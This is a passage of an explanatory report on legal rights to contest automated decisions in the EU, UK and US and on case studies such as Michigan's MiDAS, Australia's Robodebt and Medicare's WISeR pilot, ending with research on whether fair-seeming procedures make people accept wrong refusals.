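### Contesting automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, bans organisations from subjecting people to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, a law allows it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, put their side and contest the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain these rules in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art.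 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

Article 22 of the GDPR bans only decisions made solely by automated means. A decision still counts as solely automated if a clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, because the human reviewer must have the training and authority to depart from the AI's proposal. But if an official properly examines the case, Article 22 is commonly thought not to apply, even if the official tends to defer to the AI. An agency can therefore remove the GDPR right to contest by adding human oversight, leaving the person affected to rely on whatever appeal national law offers.

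The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks decided on the loans, so SCHUFA could say that it made no decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. By the same logic, a benefits refusal signed by a caseworker might still fall under Article 22 if the caseworker nearly always follows the AI's eligibility result, though the court did not rule on benefits.

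A second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, strengthened the right to reasons. A company had refused a woman a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of European consumer organisations, the court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the procedure had produced her result. The explanation had to be understandable to her and detailed enough for her to use her other rights. BEUC also cites a ruling that people need enough information to judge whether it is worth going to court. Such information would have mattered to the welfare clients in Suffolk County who did not appeal because they expected to lose.

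### A right to an explanation that may not have started

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published on the official AI Act Service Desk, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not include a right to have anyone reconsider the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner call the right to an explanation the only individual right in the strict sense in the Act, and they look to other laws for ways to challenge the decision itself.

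The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes eligibility for essential public benefits, so a European version of the childcare refusal would qualify. The annex also includes admission to schools and universities and the evaluation of learning, but probably not the assignment of seminar topics. It covers an AI that assigns Saturday shifts based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, though it is less clear whether it covers one that only matches shifts to availability. Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision, as long as the AI's output was substantial enough to influence the result. In Wendehorst and Dorffner's view, an agency that uses a high-risk system can't avoid the duty by claiming that the system played only a minor part in a particular decision.

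It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the summer's amendment did not change that date. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. An agency could argue that no system will be high-risk in law until December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then, and the amendment does not settle the point.

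The delay also applies to the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them, which now starts in December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that many people would never find out otherwise. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if a system was already in use before the new date and its design has not changed significantly.

BEUC wants the EU to link the explanation to a complaint to the authority that supervises AI products. Such a complaint could expose a badly tested system, but the authority's job is to police the product, not to grant the parent her subsidy. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this complaint should be called a remedy.

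### Britain, platform work and health insurance

The UK inherited Article 22, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lifts the general ban on automating significant decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations may now automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected about them and let those people make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. People in the UK therefore have less power than before to object to automation itself, but roughly the same power to challenge automated decisions.

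The EU's platform work directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, provide a contact person with the authority to deal with it, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or switching it off, so one worker's challenge can lead to a fix for the underlying fault. These protections do not extend to employees of an ordinary shop whose software sets their shifts.

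In the United States, health insurance has some of the most specific rules on AI. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes protections that apply as insurers increasingly use AI to review claims. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for older people, have had to judge medical need from each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other qualified professional must review a medical denial before the plan issues it. A patient can then ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, so the tone of the second refusal cannot discourage the patient from getting that review. Most other private plans must also offer an internal appeal and an outside review that binds the insurer, but the patient has to request both.

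Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary, and several other states have passed similar laws. These laws provide human oversight by limiting who may make the decision, but patients who want to challenge a clinician's decision still depend on the ordinary appeals process.

| Rule | Links it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Notice, reasons, route, reviewer and remedy | Covers people already receiving a guaranteed benefit, not new applicants |
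| GDPR Article 22 and the credit rulings | Reasons, route and reviewer | Falls away if a human really decides; the decision stands in the meantime |
| AI Act Article 86 | Reasons | No review; may not apply before December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Notice, route and reviewer | Covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| EU platform work directive | Notice, reasons, route, reviewer and remedy | Covers platform workers only |
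| Medicare Advantage rules | Notice, reasons, route and reviewer | The patient must start the first appeal |
| California's insurance law | None directly | Regulates who decides, not how to challenge the decision |

The table omits grounds for challenge because they come mostly from the law on the particular benefit, job or insurance policy. A right to contest is of little use to a worker whose contract lets the employer assign shifts as it pleases, because that worker has few grounds for objecting.

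### Tone in these laws

None of these rules requires an institution to be kind or forbids it. Replacing the cold closed notice with the warm one would not change an agency's legal position under any of them. The GDPR requires clear and plain language so that people can understand the information they receive, and a blunt letter can meet that requirement.

A few provisions come closer to regulating an AI's manner. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots in the EU have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, as the law firm Goodwin's alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. If Rubin and colleagues' results carry over, that disclosure will make people value a chatbot's sympathy somewhat less. The platform work directive prohibits automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional state, so a delivery app could not lawfully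 detect that a rider was upset and soften its refusal in response.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. "We are sorry to send you this news" falls well short of that. The ban might cover a chatbot that an agency had deliberately tuned to talk people out of valid appeals, but someone would have to prove that the chatbot's manner had changed what people did.

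## What happened in cases of automated benefits, assignments and schedules

Laws that let people challenge a decision don't show how many people do so. The best evidence on that comes from systems that failed badly enough for auditors, judges or public inquiries to count the mistakes. Most of these systems applied fixed rules written by people, and some did little more than divide one number by another. Only the two current cases, US veterans' claims and Medicare, involve machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples. The older cases therefore can't show how often today's AI makes wrong decisions. They are more useful for showing what happens afterwards, because a person who gets an unexplained refusal has to take the same steps whatever kind of software produced it.

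### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims, a job staff had done until then. Shapiro (2022) explains in a ruling for the state's Court of Appeals that MiDAS searched the records for discrepancies. It then decided, with no person involved, that the claimant had cheated in tens of thousands of cases. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

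MiDAS followed fixed rules, and many of the mistakes came from a crude calculation that spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight. He would appear to have earned $500 in every week he claimed. Officials traced 72% of the reversals in one large group of cases to this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

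The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it accused 49,910 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, some of them more than once. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, and in another 62,784 the agency imposed a penalty and nobody appealed. Only about 7% of these cases therefore went through an appeal. People who appealed usually won. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud.

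The agency later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and had to refund $20.8 million. The low appeal rate therefore can't mean that most people kept quiet because they knew they had cheated. Such figures are rare because agencies seldom re-examine decisions that nobody challenged.

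The error rates often given for MiDAS, 92% and 93%, each cover only some of its accusations. The 92% comes from the appeals. The 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases that the agency reviewed again, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The full review also allows a rare comparison of fraud findings made with and without human involvement. The software alone had decided 40,195 of the cases without an appeal, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The other 22,589 had gone to an investigator. Since the agency reversed about 44,000 findings in all, roughly 10,000 must have been in this second group, which means about 44% were reversed even when a person was involved. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference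 in reversal rates.

The chain of contestability broke at its first two links. The auditor concluded in April 2016 that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it had accused them, and OPEN MINDS adds that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time. Lillian Scott, for example, was still arguing over whether she could appeal more than nine years after her last unemployment payment in March 2014. When she tried to challenge a fraud decision, the agency told her she was too late. The Court of Appeals first ruled in 2022 that there was too little evidence that she had ever received notice. After the state's Supreme Court sent the case back, the judges had to consider whether the notices explained enough to be fair. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023) and a separate dissent, the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Dep’t of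 Labor & Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Ins Agency* (2023), describe this question.

People who found out how to appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). One person quoted there described advocates and claimants taking time off and travelling to hearings, only to have the case dismissed when they arrived.

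Appeals alone did not stop the system. The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and carried out its mass review after audits, lawsuits and press reports. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt then sued for damages. The state was still fighting their right to sue in 2020, according to Michigan Building Trades' *False unemployment fraud resolution delayed, again* (2020). In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court upheld that right and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

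### Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a much larger scale. In its Robodebt scheme, which began in earnest in 2016 and used no machine learning, the benefits agency Centrelink took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported at the time. A student who worked full time all summer and then honestly claimed benefits for the rest of the year would seem to have hidden wages for months.

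Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would normally look into it, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work, which might mean finding payslips from a job several years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the request, the government used their averaged income as the basis for a debt.

The first letters asked people to check their income online but did not make clear how much depended on the answer. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the letters for leaving out the phone number for the team handling these cases. The responsible minister had warned on television that people who owed money might end up in prison. A recipient could have been misled by the bland letter or frightened by the minister's threat.

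In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. There is no comparable count of people who challenged a debt, but some of them won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt.

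The department did not challenge Carney's reasoning on appeal, but it kept using the same method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero, leaving no debt for a judge to rule on. Deanna Amato's case went further, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. Refunds for everyone else followed in 2020.

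This is the clearest example of an appeal that works for one person and leaves the fault in place for others. The reviewers were independent and decided some cases correctly, but the agency could treat each case it lost as an isolated one. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

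The Arkansas case is unusually relevant to the question of manner because a nurse remained part of the process. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to visit each person and set the weekly hours of care by their own judgment. From 2016 they still visited and asked a long list of questions, but software used fixed rules to sort people into categories based on their answers, and each category received a set number of hours.

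Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Nurses who visited recipients could be as kind as before, but they no longer had discretion over the hours. There is no record of how recipients took the nurses' manner or whether it affected anyone's decision to appeal.

Recipients could ask for a hearing, but they had trouble challenging hours that nobody could explain to them. Legal aid lawyers sued the state, and the case exposed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the system because Arkansas had not properly consulted the public first. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court let recipients pursue claims against officials over notices that allegedly failed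 to explain the cuts.

The lawyers won by challenging how the state had adopted the rule, not whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs. A recipient with a strong grievance about her care could therefore still need a lawyer to find a different legal ground for a challenge.

### Teachers, pupils and delivery riders

In the mid-2010s, Italy's education ministry used a complicated rule-based algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country, work that officials would otherwise have done by going through rankings and preferences. Some teachers were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, while lower-ranked teachers got posts nearer to where they wanted to be.

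A teacher in that position knew the outcome and could compare it with a colleague's, so the mistake was easier to notice than a misread payslip, but she did not know the reason for it. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held in 2019 that people must be able to learn the rule an algorithm applies, in terms they can understand, and that a judge must be able to review it fully. It annulled the placements of the teachers who had brought the case. By then, a school year or more had passed since they were placed in the wrong city.

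In England, the appeal failed at a different point. Schools could not hold the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, had to replace examiners' marking. For each subject at each school, its statistical model took earlier pupils' grades, adjusted them for the current pupils' past results, and distributed them in the order teachers had ranked the class. An excellent pupil could lose a grade because earlier pupils at her school had done poorly. When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments.

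Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) lists the lack of an appeal process for students as one of the main criticisms. Schools could appeal, but mostly only if someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural error. They could not appeal on the ground that a student was better than the model predicted, even when this was true. A polite results letter with a phone number would not have helped a student whose objection was not a valid ground for appeal.

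The government dropped the algorithm's grades after four days, far sooner than any of the benefits cases ended. Hundreds of thousands of pupils had received their results on the same morning. They could compare the results with their teachers' expectations, their schools supported them, and they protested together. People accused by MiDAS or Robodebt got their letters one at a time and often thought they had made the mistake themselves. This is probably why England corrected its error with almost no successful appeals, while Michigan and Australia let errors stand for years even after people had appealed successfully.

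The delivery company Deliveroo had its Italian riders book shifts through an app that ranked them on reliability, meaning how often they missed a booked session without cancelling in time, and on how often they worked the busiest evenings. Riders with the best scores could book first on Monday mornings. The others received no refusal, but had to wait until the afternoon and choose from the remaining shifts. A human shift manager would at least have known, or could have asked, why someone had missed a Friday.

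In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled, in a case brought by trade unions, that Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory because it treated those who were ill or on strike the same as those who just didn't turn up. The court noted that Deliveroo made exceptions in some situations, such as accidents at work, so the company could take the reasons for an absence into account when it wanted to. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. By then the company had stopped using the booking system in Italy.

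A rider with a low score saw fewer shifts on the screen but received no adverse decision in the usual sense, and so had nothing to appeal. An appeal rate for such a system would therefore be close to meaningless. It took a union, which could see the pattern across many riders, to turn that pattern into something a court could examine.

### Survivors' benefits and veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs two kinds of automation that public arguments about "AI at the VA" tend to mix up. One decides some claims for monthly payments to the families of veterans who died of a condition linked to their service. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software grants the benefit and writes the letter without staff involvement. Otherwise, the claim goes to a person, so the software never denies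 a claim.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that the automated system granted 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. Auditors checked two samples of 80 claims and found that the evidence supported the grant in most cases. Estimated improper payments were modest, at $2.7 million or more, but at least 8,000 of the 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault.

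Some faults were trivial, such as items in the wrong order on an internal sheet, but others could matter to a family disputing a decision. At least 7,000 notices left out the findings in the claimant's favour, for example that the veteran's death was due to military service. Those findings bind later reviewers in all but exceptional circumstances, so a widow who thought her payment started too late would want them in writing. The letters also listed evidence as vaguely as "Proof of the Veteran's death", with no form number or date of receipt. The inspector general warned that such faults may make it harder for people to understand or appeal a decision.

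An analyst had reported part of the problem in April 2020, just before the system started, but the department closed the report that month without acting on it. Later quality checks tested whether the software had reached the right decision, but not whether the letter contained what the law required, so the system could look accurate and still be hard to challenge.

When the VA secretary announced more automation for these claims in May 2025, he promised survivors "the services, support and compassion they've earned". That promise may well have been sincere, but the faults persisted in a small sample of decisions from that autumn, and the letters still lacked the findings a survivor would need.

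The VA's other tool, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning to gather evidence for disability claims, and staff make the decision. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reported that the department's Margarita Devlin told Congress the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025.

Speed helps veterans who are waiting for money, but whether accuracy suffered is disputed. Devlin gave an accuracy rate of over 94%. A congressman replied that this was the rate per issue, and that only 83.31% of whole claims were free of error. Both figures can be right, because a claim with three issues, each with a 94% chance of being correct, has about an 83% chance of being entirely correct (0.94³). The claim-level rate is more useful to the veteran, since one wrong issue is enough to need a review.

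NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) reported that the share of claims the VA denied rose from 35% in fiscal year 2024 to 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a more senior official looks at the claim again, doubled after January 2025. This does not mean the appeal rate doubled, because the VA was also deciding more claims, and slow reviews can also lengthen the queue.

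Paul Rushing, an army veteran, got a denial letter that cited medical problems unrelated to his own and a medical finding his doctor had never made. He thought the text had been copied from someone else's letter. When he sent a new doctor's note, the VA denied him again within days and, according to documents NOTUS reviewed, failed to assess the note. Rushing knew the letter was wrong because its mistakes were obvious, but a single wrong date in a fluent letter would have been harder to catch.

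Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that VA employees blamed an automated tool for mistakes that could delay or deny benefits. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to these mistakes, because the VA had also lost 2,400 claims processors, and employees described quotas that punished slow work more than wrong work. One lawyer said that overworked staff had an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." The department told NOTUS that its accuracy had improved, and its public figures support this, with the share of error-free claims rising from about 79% in 2024 to 83%. The inspector general's office finds more errors than the VA does because it checks against a fuller standard.

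Earlier tools had problems too. MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* covers a 2023 review that found mistakes in 27% of automated high blood pressure claims. The software summarized the evidence for those claims, but the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) stressed that staff still had to search the file themselves. Staff with a quota to meet can easily skip that search when they already have a neat summary.

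Reviewers are also under pressure. In a survey commissioned by their union, 93% of attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals said they no longer had time for a completely fresh look at a case. Some send a case back to the regional office when they find the first mistake and leave any others for later, so even a veteran who does everything right can end up starting over. Employees said that an appeal also restarts the count of how long a claim has been waiting, which makes the official backlog look smaller.

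### Medicare and the right to treatment

The best recent figures on appeals come from health insurance. Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for some treatments only if the doctor gets its approval first. Insurers' staff and doctors used to read these requests, but many insurers now use AI for part of the work.

Private Medicare Advantage plans received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least in part. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials. The appeal rate has risen slowly since 2019, when it was 7.5%.

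Missing paperwork may explain part of the 80.7% reversal rate. If the first request left out a scan and the appeal included it, the plan could have been right both to refuse the request and to approve the appeal. People also probably choose their strongest cases to appeal. But when Michigan's agency re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them. KFF's figures include no such check on the 3.6 million denials.

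KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The fall from 80.7% may not be real, because the new figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Reversal rates were lower in Medicaid managed care (47%) and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces (43%). One suggested reason is that only Medicare Advantage insurers know that an outside reviewer will automatically see any denial they uphold.

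None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not. They describe the system into which AI is being introduced, where few people challenge decisions but challenges often succeed.

Traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, required advance approval for very few services until January 2026. It then started a pilot called WISeR in six states, which requires approval for services such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with tools that can include machine learning, and a human clinician must review each denial. Little is publicly known about the models. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

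Notice, the most basic step, failed almost at once. Letters from the federal Medicare agency show that in early February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters by the time the agency wrote to it later that month. In Washington, the agency complained about blank or incomplete letters. The New Jersey and Arizona companies largely blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems or were meeting deadlines again.

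The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. From an earlier batch, EFF (2026) reported that two contractors alone had denied over 20,000 requests in three months, and that one request had waited 83 days for an answer. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October. EFF is campaigning for stricter limits on such systems, but the figures come from government files.

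Early data from Texas suggest that a second review matters. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84% after a physician's review, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The review was part of the process, so patients did not have to start it. If they had needed to appeal and only one in ten had done so, most of the additional approvals would not have happened.

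The number of WISeR patients who appeal is still unknown. Members of Congress asked for the appeal rate in a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), and Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes lawmakers complaining that CMS had not released comprehensive data. One patient reported that it took more than two months to overturn a wrong denial, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

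Under the payment rules, a contractor loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal. This safeguard relies on most wrongly refused patients appealing. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. At those rates, appeals would overturn only about 9% of denials, and a contractor could keep its payment for the other 91% as long as Medicare never paid for the treatment. Appeals would overturn under 2% of denials at the 2022 rates for traditional Medicare's older approval rules, when people appealed 6.4% of denials and won 28.7% of the time. Poor quality scores cut a contractor's pay by just 5% to 10%.

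Under such a contract, a company would profit from any wording that made patients less likely to appeal. There is no sign that a WISeR contractor has tried this, and blank letters are evidence against it. Cantwell (2026), a US senator from Washington state, wants every denial to include an explanation written by a human reviewer, not by AI. That might help if reviewers give the real reason, but they could also write letters that explain nothing.

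### What the letters' tone can and cannot explain

None of these cases involved a friendly AI agent handling callers or applicants. Most of the systems were impersonal, and the available records of their letters deal far more with missing facts than with tone. Appeal rates can be low without warmth, since Michigan's agency accused people of fraud and still heard from few of them. But the Michigan case doesn't show what effect a kinder letter would have had.

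Comparisons between institutions do not settle the question either. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the appeal rate ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. A difference in tone between the two companies' letters would not show that tone caused the gap, because Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with its own medical group. Its doctors may have fewer reasons to fight its decisions, or easier ways to resolve disagreements informally, and either could explain the gap by itself.

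The cases are also a biased sample. They became known because someone found the mistakes, usually a lawyer, an auditor or a large group of people with the same complaint. The sample leaves out systems with few errors and systems whose errors nobody noticed. A system that kept people content with wrong decisions would be especially likely to be missing.

The records show much more clearly where people got stuck. The last column of the table lists the main obstacle in each case, although several cases had more than one. The appeal and reversal figures are not strictly comparable because judges holding hearings, agencies rechecking their own decisions and insurers taking a second look apply different standards.

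| Case | System and the work it took over | Scale | Challenges and results | Who corrected it | Main break in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–15 | Fixed rules; fraud investigation | 49,910 people accused | About 7% of cases settled on appeal; 8% of appeals confirmed fraud | The agency, after audits, lawsuits and press reports | Notice and reasons |
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaging; checks on income | About 433,000 people | Some won at a tribunal; no comparable rate | The government, after court cases | Reasons, and a remedy that reached only one person at a time |
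| Arkansas home care | Fixed rules; nurses' judgment of hours | Hundreds affected by one coding fault alone | No comparable rate; group lawsuits succeeded | State courts | Reasons |
| Italian teachers | Fixed rules; placement by officials | Teachers across the country | Those who sued won | Council of State | Reasons |
| England's 2020 grades | Statistical model; exam marking | Nearly 40% of A-level grades below teachers' assessments | Students could not appeal directly | The government, after protests | Grounds |
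| Deliveroo, Bologna | Ranking by fixed criteria; shift allocation | Riders using the booking system | One union case, which succeeded | Labour court, after the company had dropped the system | Notice and grounds |
| VA survivors' benefits | Fixed rules; whole decision to grant | About 8,100 grants in a year | No comparable rate | Inspector general; faults still present in late 2025 | Reasons |
| VA disability claims | Machine learning; gathering evidence | About 17% of claims contain an error | Pending higher-level reviews doubled | Reviewers, the appeals board and a court | Reviewer |
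| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Mixed, with some AI; review of requests | 4.1 million denials | 11.5% appealed; 80.7% of appeals succeeded | Insurers, on appeal | Route: few people use it |
| WISeR, 2026 | AI-assisted; new advance review | Over 20,000 denials by two contractors in three months | Appeal rate not published | Medicare agency has demanded fixes | Notice |

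## Telling acceptance apart from giving up

The childcare agency turns down four parents, and none of them appeals. The first never learned that she could. The second is sure she would lose, as were many of the people Lens studied who didn't appeal. The third thinks that an agency that writes so considerately must have checked her payslip carefully. The AI misread the payslips of all three. The fourth parent does earn too much to qualify, and she compares the letter with her payslip and agrees with the decision. She has accepted it, while the others have only acquiesced in it, but the agency's records look the same for all four.

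The parent who trusts the letter is the hardest to classify, because she would tell an interviewer that the refusal was fair. But she believes this because of the letter's tone, and she would change her mind once someone showed her that $5,920 was her pay for the year to date. A useful test is whether she would still let the refusal stand if she knew where the agency got its figure and how to challenge it.

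A satisfaction survey would not apply that test. It might pick out the parent who expects to lose, but the trusting parent would give much the same answers as the one who earns too much. MacCoun describes research in which even defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied if they saw the decision makers as honest and the process as fair, but their satisfaction does not prove that they were guilty.

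Compliance is also weak evidence that people accept a decision. MacCoun reports a survey by Tyler and Huo of Californians who had dealt with legal authorities. People's acceptance of the outcome was closely related to how much they trusted the authority (a standardised path coefficient of .46) and how fairly they felt treated (.32). For compliance, the same coefficients were only .12 and .06. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of force or punishment can also make people comply. A refused applicant complies just by doing nothing, which reveals even less about her opinion. Chao and Choi warn that people may question an AI's refusals less often. If so, the reason could be agreement or resignation.

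### The false consciousness objection

Some critics suspect that fair treatment keeps people content with decisions that harm them. They call this false consciousness, a Marxist term for the idea that political and market institutions keep workers ignorant of how capitalism works. *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (Fox, 1999) uses the social psychologist John Jost's broader definition, which covers false beliefs that go against a person's interests and help keep her at a disadvantage. Jost's examples include failing to notice an injustice, blaming oneself for it, and fatalism, such as the belief that protest is futile or exhausting. The trusting parent fits this definition well. The parent who expects to lose fits it only if appeals usually succeed, because otherwise her belief is true.

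Fox argues that the focus on fair procedure adds to false consciousness. A procedure may only look fair. It may also meet legal standards of fairness even though the rules have already decided the result, so that the hearing is a formality that makes the refusal easier to accept. Fox calls giving people a hearing before turning them down an "age-old tactic". He also thinks that researchers go from finding that people care about procedure to telling authorities how to use this. For example, he quotes Tyler and colleagues, who wrote approvingly that fair procedures provide "a cushion of support" for unpopular decisions.

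Fox believes that the law protects an unjust distribution of wealth, and this concerns him more than the occasional mistake. He might therefore object to the $4,200 limit itself. A reader who rejects that view can still share his worry about people who are content with a decision that breaks the agency's own rules.

MacCoun traces a similar worry to a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman. Con artists speak of "cooling the mark out", which means helping the victim to accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same. MacCoun adds a case that a colleague saw in an American court. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and listened to her story.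 She then agreed to the settlement, which may have been a good one, though nothing she told the judge had changed its terms.

### A say that comes too late

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard makes a decision seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision. According to MacCoun, students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set the workload. One group had no chance to comment. A second group heard a demanding tentative schedule, gave their opinion and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the decision was final but that their views were welcome anyway, listened to them, and then repeated the original decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

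Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, and they felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them plainly that they had none. The gap between speaking before and after is harder to interpret, because the students who spoke before also got an easier schedule.

Lind and colleagues acknowledged the danger. If people feel fairly treated even after hearing that their views can't matter, they are even more likely to feel this way when an authority hides this from them. AI makes such a procedure very cheap to run. An agency could end every refusal with "Tell us how this decision affects you" and have a chatbot reply patiently for as long as the parent wanted to write, without any official reading what the parent wrote.

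The students may have felt fairly treated because they wrongly believed they had some influence, or because someone had taken an interest in them. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked 129 students to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and told them the more creative half would each win $5. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas were creative. The others learned that participants normally got this chance but that they would have to write about their home town instead.

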